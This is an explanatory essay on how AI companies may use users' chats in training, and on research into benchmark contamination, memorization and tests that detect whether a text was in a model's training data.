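The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with three provincial regulators, is the most detailed outside account of how OpenAI turns chats into training examples. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The investigators interviewed employees and tested ChatGPT, but OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, so they relied largely on the company's statements about training.

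According to those statements, more than 99% of the pretraining data for these models came from public sources and the rest from licensed ones. OpenAI used only a small subset of user chats in fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes the model into an assistant. It separated each chat from the user's account and ran a filter to remove certain identifiers. Employees and contractors then reviewed the chats, with instructions to exclude anything personal. During fine-tuning, human trainers wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate and ranked several replies to the same prompt.

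So a trainer could attach a correct proof to a question that the user had typed without one, as Aiyappa and colleagues warned. If OpenAI trained on the mathematician's chat unchanged, the effect would depend on which parts the model learned to produce. Developers often train a model to reproduce only the assistant's side of a dialogue. In that case, her correction would serve only as context, but the model would be trained to reproduce the assistant's next reply, which restated the proof with her inequality in it.

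A filter that removes personal information would still leave the mathematics in a user's conversation. If a user writes, "This is Professor Martin. Step three fails when the function changes sign, so bound its square instead," a perfect filter would mask only the name. The Canadian regulators found that the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could leave a person's opinions in the text. OpenAI has since built a better filter, which masks names, phone numbers and anything else that would link an opinion to an identifiable person. After some extra training on a public benchmark, it caught 98 to 99% of the personal information there and wrongly flagged 3 to 6% of other text.

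De-identification also makes the text harder to withdraw. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs the chat for safety or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. After that separation, OpenAI could no longer find the chat by looking up her account, though it could still search its data for the wording of her proof.

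A company could also add de-identified chats to a much larger body of training text. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A 2,000-token chat, included once, would make up less than one part in five billion. The data would contain the user's whole solution, but the model would probably be much less likely to retain it than if a trainer had chosen it as one of a few thousand examples.

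### Human review and Project Lily

People who read chats can pass on an idea without copying any text. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique the replies. The documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

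The reviewers do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. In a small research field, that could be enough for a knowledgeable reader to guess who wrote a proof.

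A reviewer who read the March chat might only score the reply, or she might also see that the model handles this kind of inequality badly and write ten new exercises on it. A later model would then learn the method from exercises that share no sentence with the chat, so a search of the training data for the mathematician's words would find nothing.

There is no public evidence that Project Lily worked this way. The tasks Cox describes concern the quality and manner of ChatGPT's replies, and contractors hired for that may not be able to recognise a new mathematical idea. OpenAI does commission new training tasks from experts. For GPT-6 Astra, it had experienced professionals create examples of real-world knowledge work, but it has not said whether any of those tasks came from ideas in users' chats.

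Cox thought most users probably did not realise that people might read their chats. OpenAI had told them, though not prominently. The Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT showed a notice about review and training only once, when a user created an account, and that people using the web version without an account saw it only after sending their first prompt. In March 2026 OpenAI told the Quebec regulator that it would show the notice before the first chat.

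Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human reviewers, as it confirmed to Cox. Constantin reports that the company removes account identifiers and then reviews the chats of users who have switched the setting on. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats, but the notice doesn't show how Google then uses those chats in training.

### Data written by earlier models

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it may use "information and our models" to produce synthetic prompts and other training material. It lists what users provide among its sources of information but does not specify whether it bases synthetic prompts on their chats.

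Even if a later model doesn't train on a chat directly, an earlier model that did can pass on what it learned. Suppose a mathematician uses an inequality in a chat, and the earlier model learns it. The company then has that model write 1,000 worked proofs, 20 of which use the inequality, and trains the next model on all 1,000. The proofs don't contain her wording or her original problem, but they apply her technique in 20 settings instead of one, which may make it easier to learn. The technique can also fail to reach the next model, for example if the earlier model never learned it or the company discarded those 20 proofs as faulty.

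Privacy settings do little to keep a conversation from reaching a later model. Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that after a person opts out, it will stop using their stored chats in future training runs, but the data remains in models it has already trained. The promise does not clearly cover a proof written by one of those models, because the proof is not a stored chat.

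The chain could cross from one company to another. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, specialised internal models and third-party models, none of which it names in the latter two groups, to write synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If a third-party model had learned from a user's chat, some of the content could have reached GPT-6 Astra even though the user had never used an OpenAI product.

### Public copies

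A public copy can preserve the whole conversation, including names. ChatGPT lets users share a chat through a link, and a researcher collected nearly 100,000 shared chats after Google had indexed them, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Another researcher found more than 130,000 conversations with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots on the Internet Archive, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*.

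OpenAI says that it may train on freely accessible web pages and posts, which can include public chats, though a chat being public does not mean that a developer trained on it. Changing a ChatGPT setting has no effect on a copy that someone else has posted on another site. Usually only the owner of that site, and not the person who wrote the chat, can ask OpenAI's crawler not to visit it.

Papers and code matter more for research problems. If the mathematician posted her repaired proof as a preprint in April, a model released in September could have learned it from the preprint without training on her chat. The same is true if a co-author put the proof in lecture notes or a public code repository. Anyone who suspects that a private chat leaked into a model has to look for such copies first.

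### What the companies' rules allow

The "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which permits training on a user's conversations, is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but doesn't promise this for earlier ones, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that the setting is not retroactive. Archiving a chat doesn't change whether it can be used for training.

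When a user opts out, Anthropic excludes both her new chats and her stored ones from future training runs, though not from runs that have already started. If she chatted in March and opted out in April, OpenAI could still use the March chat in a run that began in June, but Anthropic could not. Even after an opt-out, Anthropic may use conversations that its safety classifiers flag for safety research and for its internal safety models.

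OpenAI's opt-out has other gaps besides the one for ratings:

- Codex, its programming agent, has a separate "Include environments" setting for the material surrounding a task. Opting out in ChatGPT does not change it, so a tester who keeps an answer key in the same project folder should check both settings. Anthropic's single setting covers coding sessions in Claude Code on personal plans.
- People in OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue for cybersecurity work, may have their sessions used to improve models even with the main setting off.
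- A temporary chat becomes an ordinary chat if the user saves it, and then follows the account's usual training setting.

Opting out also limits human review. OpenAI says that its staff and contractors may read a user's chats to improve its models unless the user opts out, and that after an opt-out they may still read them to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters.

Most benchmark testers use the programming interface (API). OpenAI does not train on API traffic, or on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, unless the organisation agrees to share it. At least for a tester who trusts this policy, that weakens La Malfa and colleagues' concern that merely running a benchmark gives it to the developer. She still has reason to check her organisation's settings, because OpenAI lets account owners share their evaluation and fine-tuning data, and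 evaluation data often includes the correct answers. This sharing is off by default, but an administrator could have turned it on without telling her.

ChatGPT's rules for opting out of training have changed since its launch, so the current ones are a poor guide to old chats. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, users could opt out only by contacting support. OpenAI added an online form in February 2023 and a setting in April, but until April 2024 anyone who used the setting had to give up their chat history. Some people using ChatGPT without an account in a phone's browser could not find the option until a fix in November 2025. The Canadian regulators report that by October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. A test that someone typed into ChatGPT in its first year was therefore very probably eligible for training.

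### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

In the training summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with "the AI model", and "yes" when asked about interactions with its other services and products, naming ChatGPT and Codex.

The answers probably don't contradict each other. OpenAI dated the summary 2 September 2026, the day before GPT-6 Astra reached the EU market. The public had not yet talked to that model, so there were no such conversations to train on. People had been talking to its predecessors through ChatGPT and Codex, and those conversations fall under the "yes". A reader who saw only the "no" could easily conclude that OpenAI had used no chats.

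The "yes" also doesn't show how much user data went into training, since OpenAI would tick the same box for a few thousand selected chats as for several billion. OpenAI adds that it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra", subject to users' settings, but gives no quantity. The form calls for the approximate amount of text, images, audio and video in the training data as a whole, without a separate figure for user data.

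The summary also does not show at which stage of training OpenAI used the chats. OpenAI might have used them in pretraining, as examples to imitate, as prompts for reinforcement learning or in some mixture of these, and the likely effect on a test score differs greatly between these uses. The summary mentions filters for personal information, quality, safety and illegal content, but none for benchmark questions or unpublished research. Such a filter may still exist, since the form has no question about one.

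OpenAI says the datasets come from various periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". The form asks for the latest date, so the natural reading is that collection stopped by then, although the literal wording leaves room for later data. The only source with its own dates is OpenAI's web crawl, which ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, so the August data must have come from elsewhere. It could be user data, but synthetic data, material from partners or newly commissioned examples would explain it just as well.

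OpenAI also says that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, but it does not extend the August date to them. A tester who compares GPT-6 Astra with a later release covered by the same summary cannot assume that the data for both ends on the same date.

### From a chat to a release

We can sort many cases using these rules and dates. Suppose the mathematician has a personal ChatGPT account with default settings. She discusses her problem on 10 March 2026 and opts out on 20 April. OpenAI finishes collecting data on 6 August and releases GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

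| What she did | Could it have shaped GPT-6 Astra's weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted on 10 March, then opted out on 20 April | Possible | The opt-out covers new conversations |
| Chatted on 10 March and deleted the chat on 20 April | Possible | OpenAI may already have de-identified a copy |
| Chatted on 5 May and gave no rating | Ruled out by policy | She had opted out |
| Chatted on 5 May and clicked thumbs-down | Possible | A rating releases the whole conversation |
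| Used the API on 10 March with data sharing off | Ruled out by policy | OpenAI excludes API data by default |
| Posted the March chat on a public website in April | Possible | The web crawl ran until about May |
| Chatted for the first time on 12 August | Impossible | Data collection had ended |

The last row is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how the chat reached the model. Even a chat that arrived through a reviewer's exercise or another model's synthetic proof had to take place before the company collected the resulting data. This check relies on an accurate date, but not on any privacy setting working. It applies only to the weights, so with memory on, GPT-6 Astra could still have received a note of the August chat when she tried the problem again in September.

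"Ruled out by policy" is a weaker finding because it assumes that OpenAI applied every setting correctly and that she remembers which settings she chose. It also covers only her account. If she sent the problem to a colleague who pasted it into ChatGPT with the default settings, that chat was eligible for training, whatever her own settings were.

None of the rows is "documented". OpenAI has documented that it trained GPT-6 Astra on data from some ChatGPT and Codex users, and that some users' ratings helped shape GPT-4o. But only OpenAI could document the mathematician's case, because that would require finding her chat, or material derived from it, in the data for that release.

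"Possible" covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a company trains on one eligible chat in every 1,000, chosen at random. A private problem that one person typed once has a 0.1% chance of inclusion. If 1,000 people each typed in the same benchmark question, the chance that at least one of those chats was included is

1 − (999/1,000)^1,000 = 63%

The real fraction is unknown, and companies do not choose chats at random. Reviewers may prefer long expert conversations in which the user corrects the model, which would make the mathematician's chat more likely to be chosen. But unless selection strongly favours chats like hers, a well-known benchmark question is far more likely than her unpublished problem to have reached the training data through somebody's chat.

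## How much does earlier exposure raise a score?

Researchers have measured the effect of exposure by deliberately putting test questions into models' training data. The increase in scores ranged from zero to more than 50 points, depending on the conditions. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and most of the experiments did not use chats. The concern began with chats with commercial models, for which the evidence is weaker.

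### The first suspicions about ChatGPT

The worry goes back to early 2023, when Aiyappa and colleagues' study of tweets could neither prove nor disprove leakage. The study covered two sets of tweets that other researchers had tested on ChatGPT in late 2022. By February, the score had risen by 6.1 points on the first set but by only 0.74 on the second, P-Stance, so entering a test into ChatGPT did not reliably raise its later score. Aiyappa and colleagues had entered the first set again in January, but its score fell between January and February, which makes the extra exposure a doubtful explanation for its larger gain. To explain the drop, they suggested that the model might have forgotten some of what it had learned, or that OpenAI had made it more diplomatic.

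In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues estimated how much test material researchers had given OpenAI through the ChatGPT website. They searched for papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late November 2022 to early October 2023, found 255 and kept the 212 that contained a relevant evaluation. OpenAI's policy excluded API data from training, so they checked which papers had used the website and found 90. They then worked out how much of each dataset had been entered. They assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset unless it mentioned sampling, and if several papers used the same dataset, they counted only the largest amount. The total came to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, more than half of which had been entered almost in full.

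This total counts samples that OpenAI could have used in training. Balloccu and colleagues left the effect on scores to future work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of these chats were among the small subset that the company used in fine-tuning. Not all 4.7 million samples were test questions, either. About 94% came from datasets that researchers had treated as a whole, and only 5.6%, or about 264,000, came from portions reserved for testing or development. But the count leaves out unpublished experiments and the trial runs that researchers make while working out a prompt.

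Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for an effect of earlier exposure on scores. They tested 12 models, including five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets, and compared datasets published before each model's training data was collected with those published after. Models beat a program that always gives the most common answer significantly more often on the older datasets. The newer datasets do not seem to have been harder, since models trained specifically for each task did about equally well on old and new ones.

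Li and Flanigan also picked out 51 pairings in which the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model could not produce an example of the task when asked. The model significantly beat the simple program in only one of them. However, they did not require the model's example to match a real one, so they would have excluded any model that understood the task well enough to invent an example, leaving mostly weaker models.

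Their most striking result concerns Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries. Li and Flanigan counted how often each model wrote exactly the query in the dataset without having seen the names of the database's tables. The models with more exact matches also had higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.88. (The paper gives 0.88 as R in one place and as R² in another, but the relationship is strong either way.)

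The exact matches are good evidence that some models had been trained on Spider, because table names are hard to guess. But the correlation does not show that this exposure caused the higher accuracy. Each data point is a different model, and a better-trained model would tend both to memorize more of the dataset and to write better queries. Measuring the effect of exposure would require two copies of one model, trained alike except that only one was trained on Spider. Li and Flanigan accept that they cannot determine how much contamination contributed.

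In one of Li and Flanigan's cases, later GPT-3 models did notably well on a dataset of US central bank texts, though the dataset was published after the models' data cutoff. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on the prompts from those tests, which were user data. OpenAI's policy allowed training on API data until March 2023. But the later models may also have scored well because they were better, even if they had never seen the dataset.

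### Training on users' prompts

No public experiment appears to have added ordinary chat logs to a frontier model's training while changing nothing else. The closest experiment, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), used a much smaller model and data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give two models the same prompt and vote for the better reply.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mix. They tested each copy on 500 other difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging whether the copy's replies beat those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

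| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed flat or slipped a little. Memory of particular prompts probably explains only a small part of the gain. About 9% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 came back in the same or nearly the same form in January 2025. If a similar share of the test prompts had close copies in the training data, winning every one of those contests could add at most 9 points, but the win rate rose by 26. Most of the gain must have come from learning what Arena users tend to ask and what sort of reply the judge prefers.

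This matters for chat logs in general, because a developer's model could score higher on tests that resemble its users' requests without having seen any of the test questions. The size of the gain is less certain because the researchers trained only one model per mix, used a language model as the judge, and replaced other material, including mathematics and code, with the Arena data.

### Training on the test itself

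In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) went further and deliberately trained models on test questions to see how much cheating would help. Their team at Inria, the French national computing institute, had built open French-English models with disappointing benchmark scores, and continued training them on a mix that included the benchmarks' test questions. The table shows the models' scores before and after this training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage.

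| Accuracy before → after | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 billion | 24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.8 → 39.1 | 54.9 → 59.2 | 55.9 → 70.9 |
| HellaSwag | 51.8 → 53.5 | 72.7 → 74.5 | 75.6 → 88.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, French | 32.9 → 34.6 | 51.1 → 53.0 | 51.5 → 65.7 |
| HellaSwag, French | 47.3 → 49.6 | 65.9 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 86.3 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, and the largest gained 13 to 21 points. Godey and colleagues did not design their experiment to test the effect of model size, so the amount of test data may have differed between models. However, other experiments also find that larger models gain more.

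Godey and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with different shares of test data in the mix. Test data had to make up 16% of the mix before the model caught up with Qwen2-7B, a rival of similar size. At higher shares, the model went over the test questions hundreds of times and still did not answer them all correctly. Godey and colleagues think the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from memorising the tests. When they raised the share above 75%, the model did memorise them, and its scores collapsed if the wording of the prompt differed even slightly from the training version. The contaminated models also wrote less coherent and less original text, a drawback for any developer that wanted to cheat this way.

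### How the effect fades

Few developers would train a model on the same test hundreds of times. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of fewer repetitions by training models from scratch. They took questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, inserted some of them with their answers into the training data between 4 and 144 times, and kept 10,000 others out. Because the same model answers both the exposed and the unexposed questions, the gap between the two accuracies directly measures the effect of contamination.

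| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

These gains apply only to the exposed questions. For a whole benchmark,

inflation = share of questions exposed × gain per exposed question

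If 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions had each appeared four times in the 1.6-billion-parameter model's training data, its score would rise by 0.2 × 15.5, or about 3 points. That is less than the 5-point standard error in the earlier example of two releases that scored 60 and 70. Exposure of this kind would explain the whole ten-point difference only if about 64 of the 100 questions had been in the newer model's training data.

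The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as "Chinchilla-optimal". Developers now usually train for much longer, which gradually removes the effect. Bordt and colleagues showed a 124-million-parameter model some test questions during one early stretch of training, then continued with fresh text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it hadn't seen, even when it had seen them 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when they kept reusing the same text instead, so the forgetting depends on new text.

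They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. If the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) is γ and the decay setting is λ, then after T steps an earlier adjustment keeps only

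(1 − γλ)^T

of its original size. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In their small model, Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting ran even faster than this formula predicts. Applying the formula to Meta's Llama 3 405B, they estimated that the model had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. This is a long extrapolation, since Llama 3 405B is more than 3,000 times the size of the model on which they checked the formula.

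*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) later repeated the experiment, with less reassuring results. After a similar amount of further training, the model still scored significantly higher on questions it had seen 144 times.

The effect of exposure also depends on when it happens during pretraining. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted test questions and other texts at random into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. When they came only in the last quarter, it retained more than if they had been spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead found the strongest effect with evenly spaced copies, so it isn't clear whether late or evenly spaced exposure has more effect. In both studies, early exposure faded most.

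Models can forget test items during pretraining, but this is only limited reassurance when the items came from users' chats. OpenAI used chats to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so there may be little later training for the models to forget those items.

Fine-tuning can also restore an advantage from earlier exposure that seemed to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four small models on five copies of two test sets, one of arithmetic word problems and one of programming exercises, and then on 23 billion tokens of clean text. By then the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After fine-tuning on separate practice questions, the contaminated models moved ahead again, mostly by 2 to 4 points. The arithmetic test has only about 1,300 questions, so a gap of that size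 in any one model could be noise, but the gap reappeared in nearly every model on both tests, which is the main evidence for the effect.

### Answers, copies and size

The best evidence that exposure to questions without their answers raises scores little comes from machine translation, where the question is a sentence and the answer is its translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added the original sentences, their translations, or both to the training data of two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Adding both raised BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for how closely a translation matches a reference, by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger. Adding only the sentences or only the translations had small, inconsistent effects, and more copies did not increase them.

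The pairs had no effect for three languages that were otherwise missing from the training data. A model apparently needs some grasp of a language before it can use the answers. This may help explain why larger models gain more from exposure, at least until they can answer most of the questions without it.

Balloccu and colleagues are more worried about questions without answers. They argue that people who test a chatbot supply instructions along with each question, and cite research in which fine-tuning on such material improved performance even without the answers. The two findings are compatible, because the translation experiment added bare sentences during pretraining. Reinforcement learning can also train a model on questions without showing it a written answer, because the developer only has to reward correct attempts. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning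 Models* (2025) tested this with benchmark questions and found no significant advantage over training on clean questions after a short period of training.

The number of copies needed to raise a score depends heavily on the form of the answer. In the *Hubble* experiments, a single copy raised accuracy on three tests with short or multiple-choice answers. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) used competition mathematics problems, for which a model must write out a solution. Models with 34 million to 344 million parameters gained almost nothing from ten or fewer copies of the test set, but their scores jumped at around 100 copies.

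Some simple arithmetic shows why a long answer is harder to recite. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of producing each token of a memorised solution correctly, and one slip ruins it. The chance of getting through a 400-token solution is

0.99^400 = 1.8%

If a model has a 99.99% chance of reproducing each token of a memorized solution, it has a 96% chance of reproducing 400 tokens without error. A multiple-choice question requires only a slight preference for the right option, so much weaker memory can be enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that long solutions were harder to reproduce, and that letting the model vary its wording more freely cut some heavily contaminated scores by a factor of 40.

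The mathematician's proof is closer to a competition solution than to a multiple-choice question. If her March chat went into pretraining once, among trillions of other tokens, these experiments make it unlikely that a later model could recite the proof. But it remains possible, because today's leading models are far larger than any that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and larger models need fewer copies of a text to recite it. Reciting just the one inequality that repairs the third step might also be enough.

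### Recall and learned skill

The same exposure to a question can lead a model to remember the answer, which improves its performance on that question only, or to learn from practice, which also improves its performance on new questions of the same kind. Testing the model on questions that were not in its training data distinguishes the two effects.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that contaminated models were purely recalling answers. When the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, even the heavily contaminated models scored practically zero. But so did the clean models, which were too small to do competition mathematics at all. The experiment therefore shows that a very weak model can only memorise such problems, and is little evidence of what a strong one would learn from them.

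The *Hubble* models were larger, but they also mostly memorized the benchmark questions they were trained on, which generally did not help them answer the rest of the benchmark. A model trained on reworded MMLU questions could not answer the originals.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) got a very different result by fine-tuning a model. They used three benchmarks, MuSR (long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MBPP (short programming exercises). They split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one half, using either exact copies of the problems or new versions with the same underlying logic.

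| Benchmark | Training material | Gain on exposed half | Gain on unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies or new versions | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | New versions | 2 | 7 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on puzzles it had never seen as on those it had, so recall cannot explain the gain. On the other two benchmarks, exact copies helped more with the exposed half than with the unseen half, which suggests a mixture of recall and skill. The last row is odd because the new versions helped least with the exercises they imitated. This may partly reflect noise.

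The skill was narrow: scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect "shallow generalization". That conclusion is less certain than the gains, because the related test for MuSR was so hard that the model scored 28% on it, when guessing would give about 24%, and the related test for the logic puzzles was a set of science questions.

The form of the training probably explains much of the difference from *Hubble*. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write step-by-step reasoning for each question, then trained Olmo 3 on both the reasoning and the answers. An expert's correction in a chat is closer to such reasoning than to a bare answer key. If a trainer turned the mathematician's repair into a few worked examples, a later model might learn to use her inequality on problems she had never typed in.

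Such examples could raise scores even if they were rare. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 items in Olmo 3's training data matched a benchmark question in substance. When they fine-tuned models on data containing new versions of MuSR puzzles at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR puzzles rose by 10 to 11 points.

The type of training can also determine whether exposure leads to recall or to skill. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, fine-tuning on worked answers widened the contaminated models' lead only on the tests they had seen. Reinforcement learning also gave them a lead, though a smaller one, on two similar tests they had not seen. As model size increased, the gap between the seen and unseen arithmetic tests grew with fine-tuning but shrank with reinforcement learning.

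Even crude training on test questions sometimes raises scores on tests the model was not trained on. Godey and colleagues tested their contaminated 8-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks that they had kept out of the training mix. Its accuracy on CareQA, a healthcare test, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%, but its accuracy on two of the others barely changed. They do not explain the jump. The model may have learned medical facts from the benchmarks it was trained on, or just become better at multiple-choice questions.

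The equal gains on the two halves of MuSR are not contamination as defined here, because the model did as well on unseen puzzles as on exposed ones. A tester who wrote new MuSR puzzles would correctly find that the model had improved at them, but she would be wrong to conclude that it had become better at reasoning in general.

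## Can an outsider show that a conversation was used in training?

In the experiments on exposure, the researchers knew which texts they had put into the training data. A user who suspects that a company trained on her chat can only look for signs of it in the model's behaviour. Researchers call this membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied it on systems simpler than ChatGPT, built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

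Existing tests can sometimes show that a model has memorised a text that appeared many times in its training data, but none can reliably detect a single ordinary chat. A user who puts a randomly chosen string into her chat can later prove that the chat was used in training, but only if the model retains the string.

### Completing a text from its opening

The simplest test gives the model the first part of a text and checks whether it writes the rest, so it requires only the model's replies. Wu and colleagues found that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, could complete 54.6% of them word for word, but almost none of the problems published after its training. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) shows that the test can miss texts that were in the training data and flag texts that were not, though it does not dispute Wu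 and colleagues' result.

A model can complete a text it has never seen if the ending is predictable. Anand tested seven open-weight models on 60 competition problems, half of them newer than every model. Given 40% or 60% of a problem, no model completed the rest exactly. Given 80%, the models succeeded 8.6% of the time overall and 6.2% of the time on the problems that were certainly new to them. Such problems often end with a short request like "Find m+n," which may be the only part missing. If the mathematician gave a new release nearly all of her March proof and it supplied the last line, she would learn very little about whether her conversation was used in training.

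Anand's remedy is to give the same text to models from other families and ignore any completion that they come close to matching. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still recalled 11.4% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, while the five models outside its family each recalled less than 2%. This comparison could miss exposure to a popular benchmark, because the other models may have been trained on it too. It suits a private chat better, because other companies' models should never have been trained on it.

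The test can also miss exposure. Two of the seven models were DeepSeek's fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math models, and one was built on the model that had completed more than half of MATH-500. Both recalled almost nothing that the other families did not. They may have lost the exact words but kept the benefit of the exposure, though Anand did not test this.

Developers can also block the test. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) report in *Data Contamination Quiz* that the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 would complete benchmark items when asked, but the November 2023 snapshot often refused. A tester comparing the two could have wrongly concluded that only the older snapshot had been trained on the items.

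### Picking the original among altered copies

Golchin and Surdeanu's multiple-choice quiz avoids such refusals because the model answers with a single letter. The options for each question are the original text, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options". A model that has memorised the original should pick it more often than chance.

Models also favour certain letters regardless of content, so the quiz has two rounds. In the first, none of the options is the original. On 100 news items from a dataset called AG News, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. In the second round, the testers put the originals in the positions the model had avoided. GPT-4 chose B 88 times when the originals were there, and D 75 times when they were there instead. The highest of these results is the upper estimate of contamination,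 and the lower estimate allows for lucky guesses:

lower estimate = (a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the share of questions on which the model chose the original, and b is the share on which it chose the same position when no original was there.

To check the quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets newer than the models. The quiz's upper estimates were 70% to 87% for items used in that training and 2% to 5% for other items from the same datasets. The quiz therefore worked well in this case, where the testers had comparable texts that the models had not seen.

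A more recent use of the quiz lacked such texts. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) studied whether models could define queer slang. They first gave four models the quiz, using 100 example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where the public posts slang definitions, and altered copies written by GPT-5.5.

| Model | Estimated contamination |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3–62% |
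| Llama 4 Scout | 10.8–17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5–15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% |

The range for Claude follows from the formula if Claude chose the original 62 times and chose the same position 11 times when no original was there, since (0.62 − 0.11)/0.89 = 57.3%. This range is not a margin of error, and the choice of 100 sentences adds a separate uncertainty of about 10 points either way.

Denitto and Savoldi read the result as a sign that Claude had seen more user-generated content of this kind in training. That is plausible, but they report no quiz on comparable sentences that nobody had posted. A strong model might be able to tell the version a person wrote from the ones GPT-5.5 had altered, even if it had never seen any of them.

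*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows why the comparison matters. The study gave GPT-6 Luna and another closed model a similar quiz on 200 published descriptions of places, with small changes to the coordinates and distances in the false copies. GPT-6 Luna gave the original the highest probability 47.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The study then repeated the quiz with 200 new descriptions, made by combining details of different places and altered in the same way. GPT-6 Luna again preferred the unaltered version 47.2% of the time. It could not have memorized the new descriptions, so something else about the unaltered text must have led the model to prefer it.

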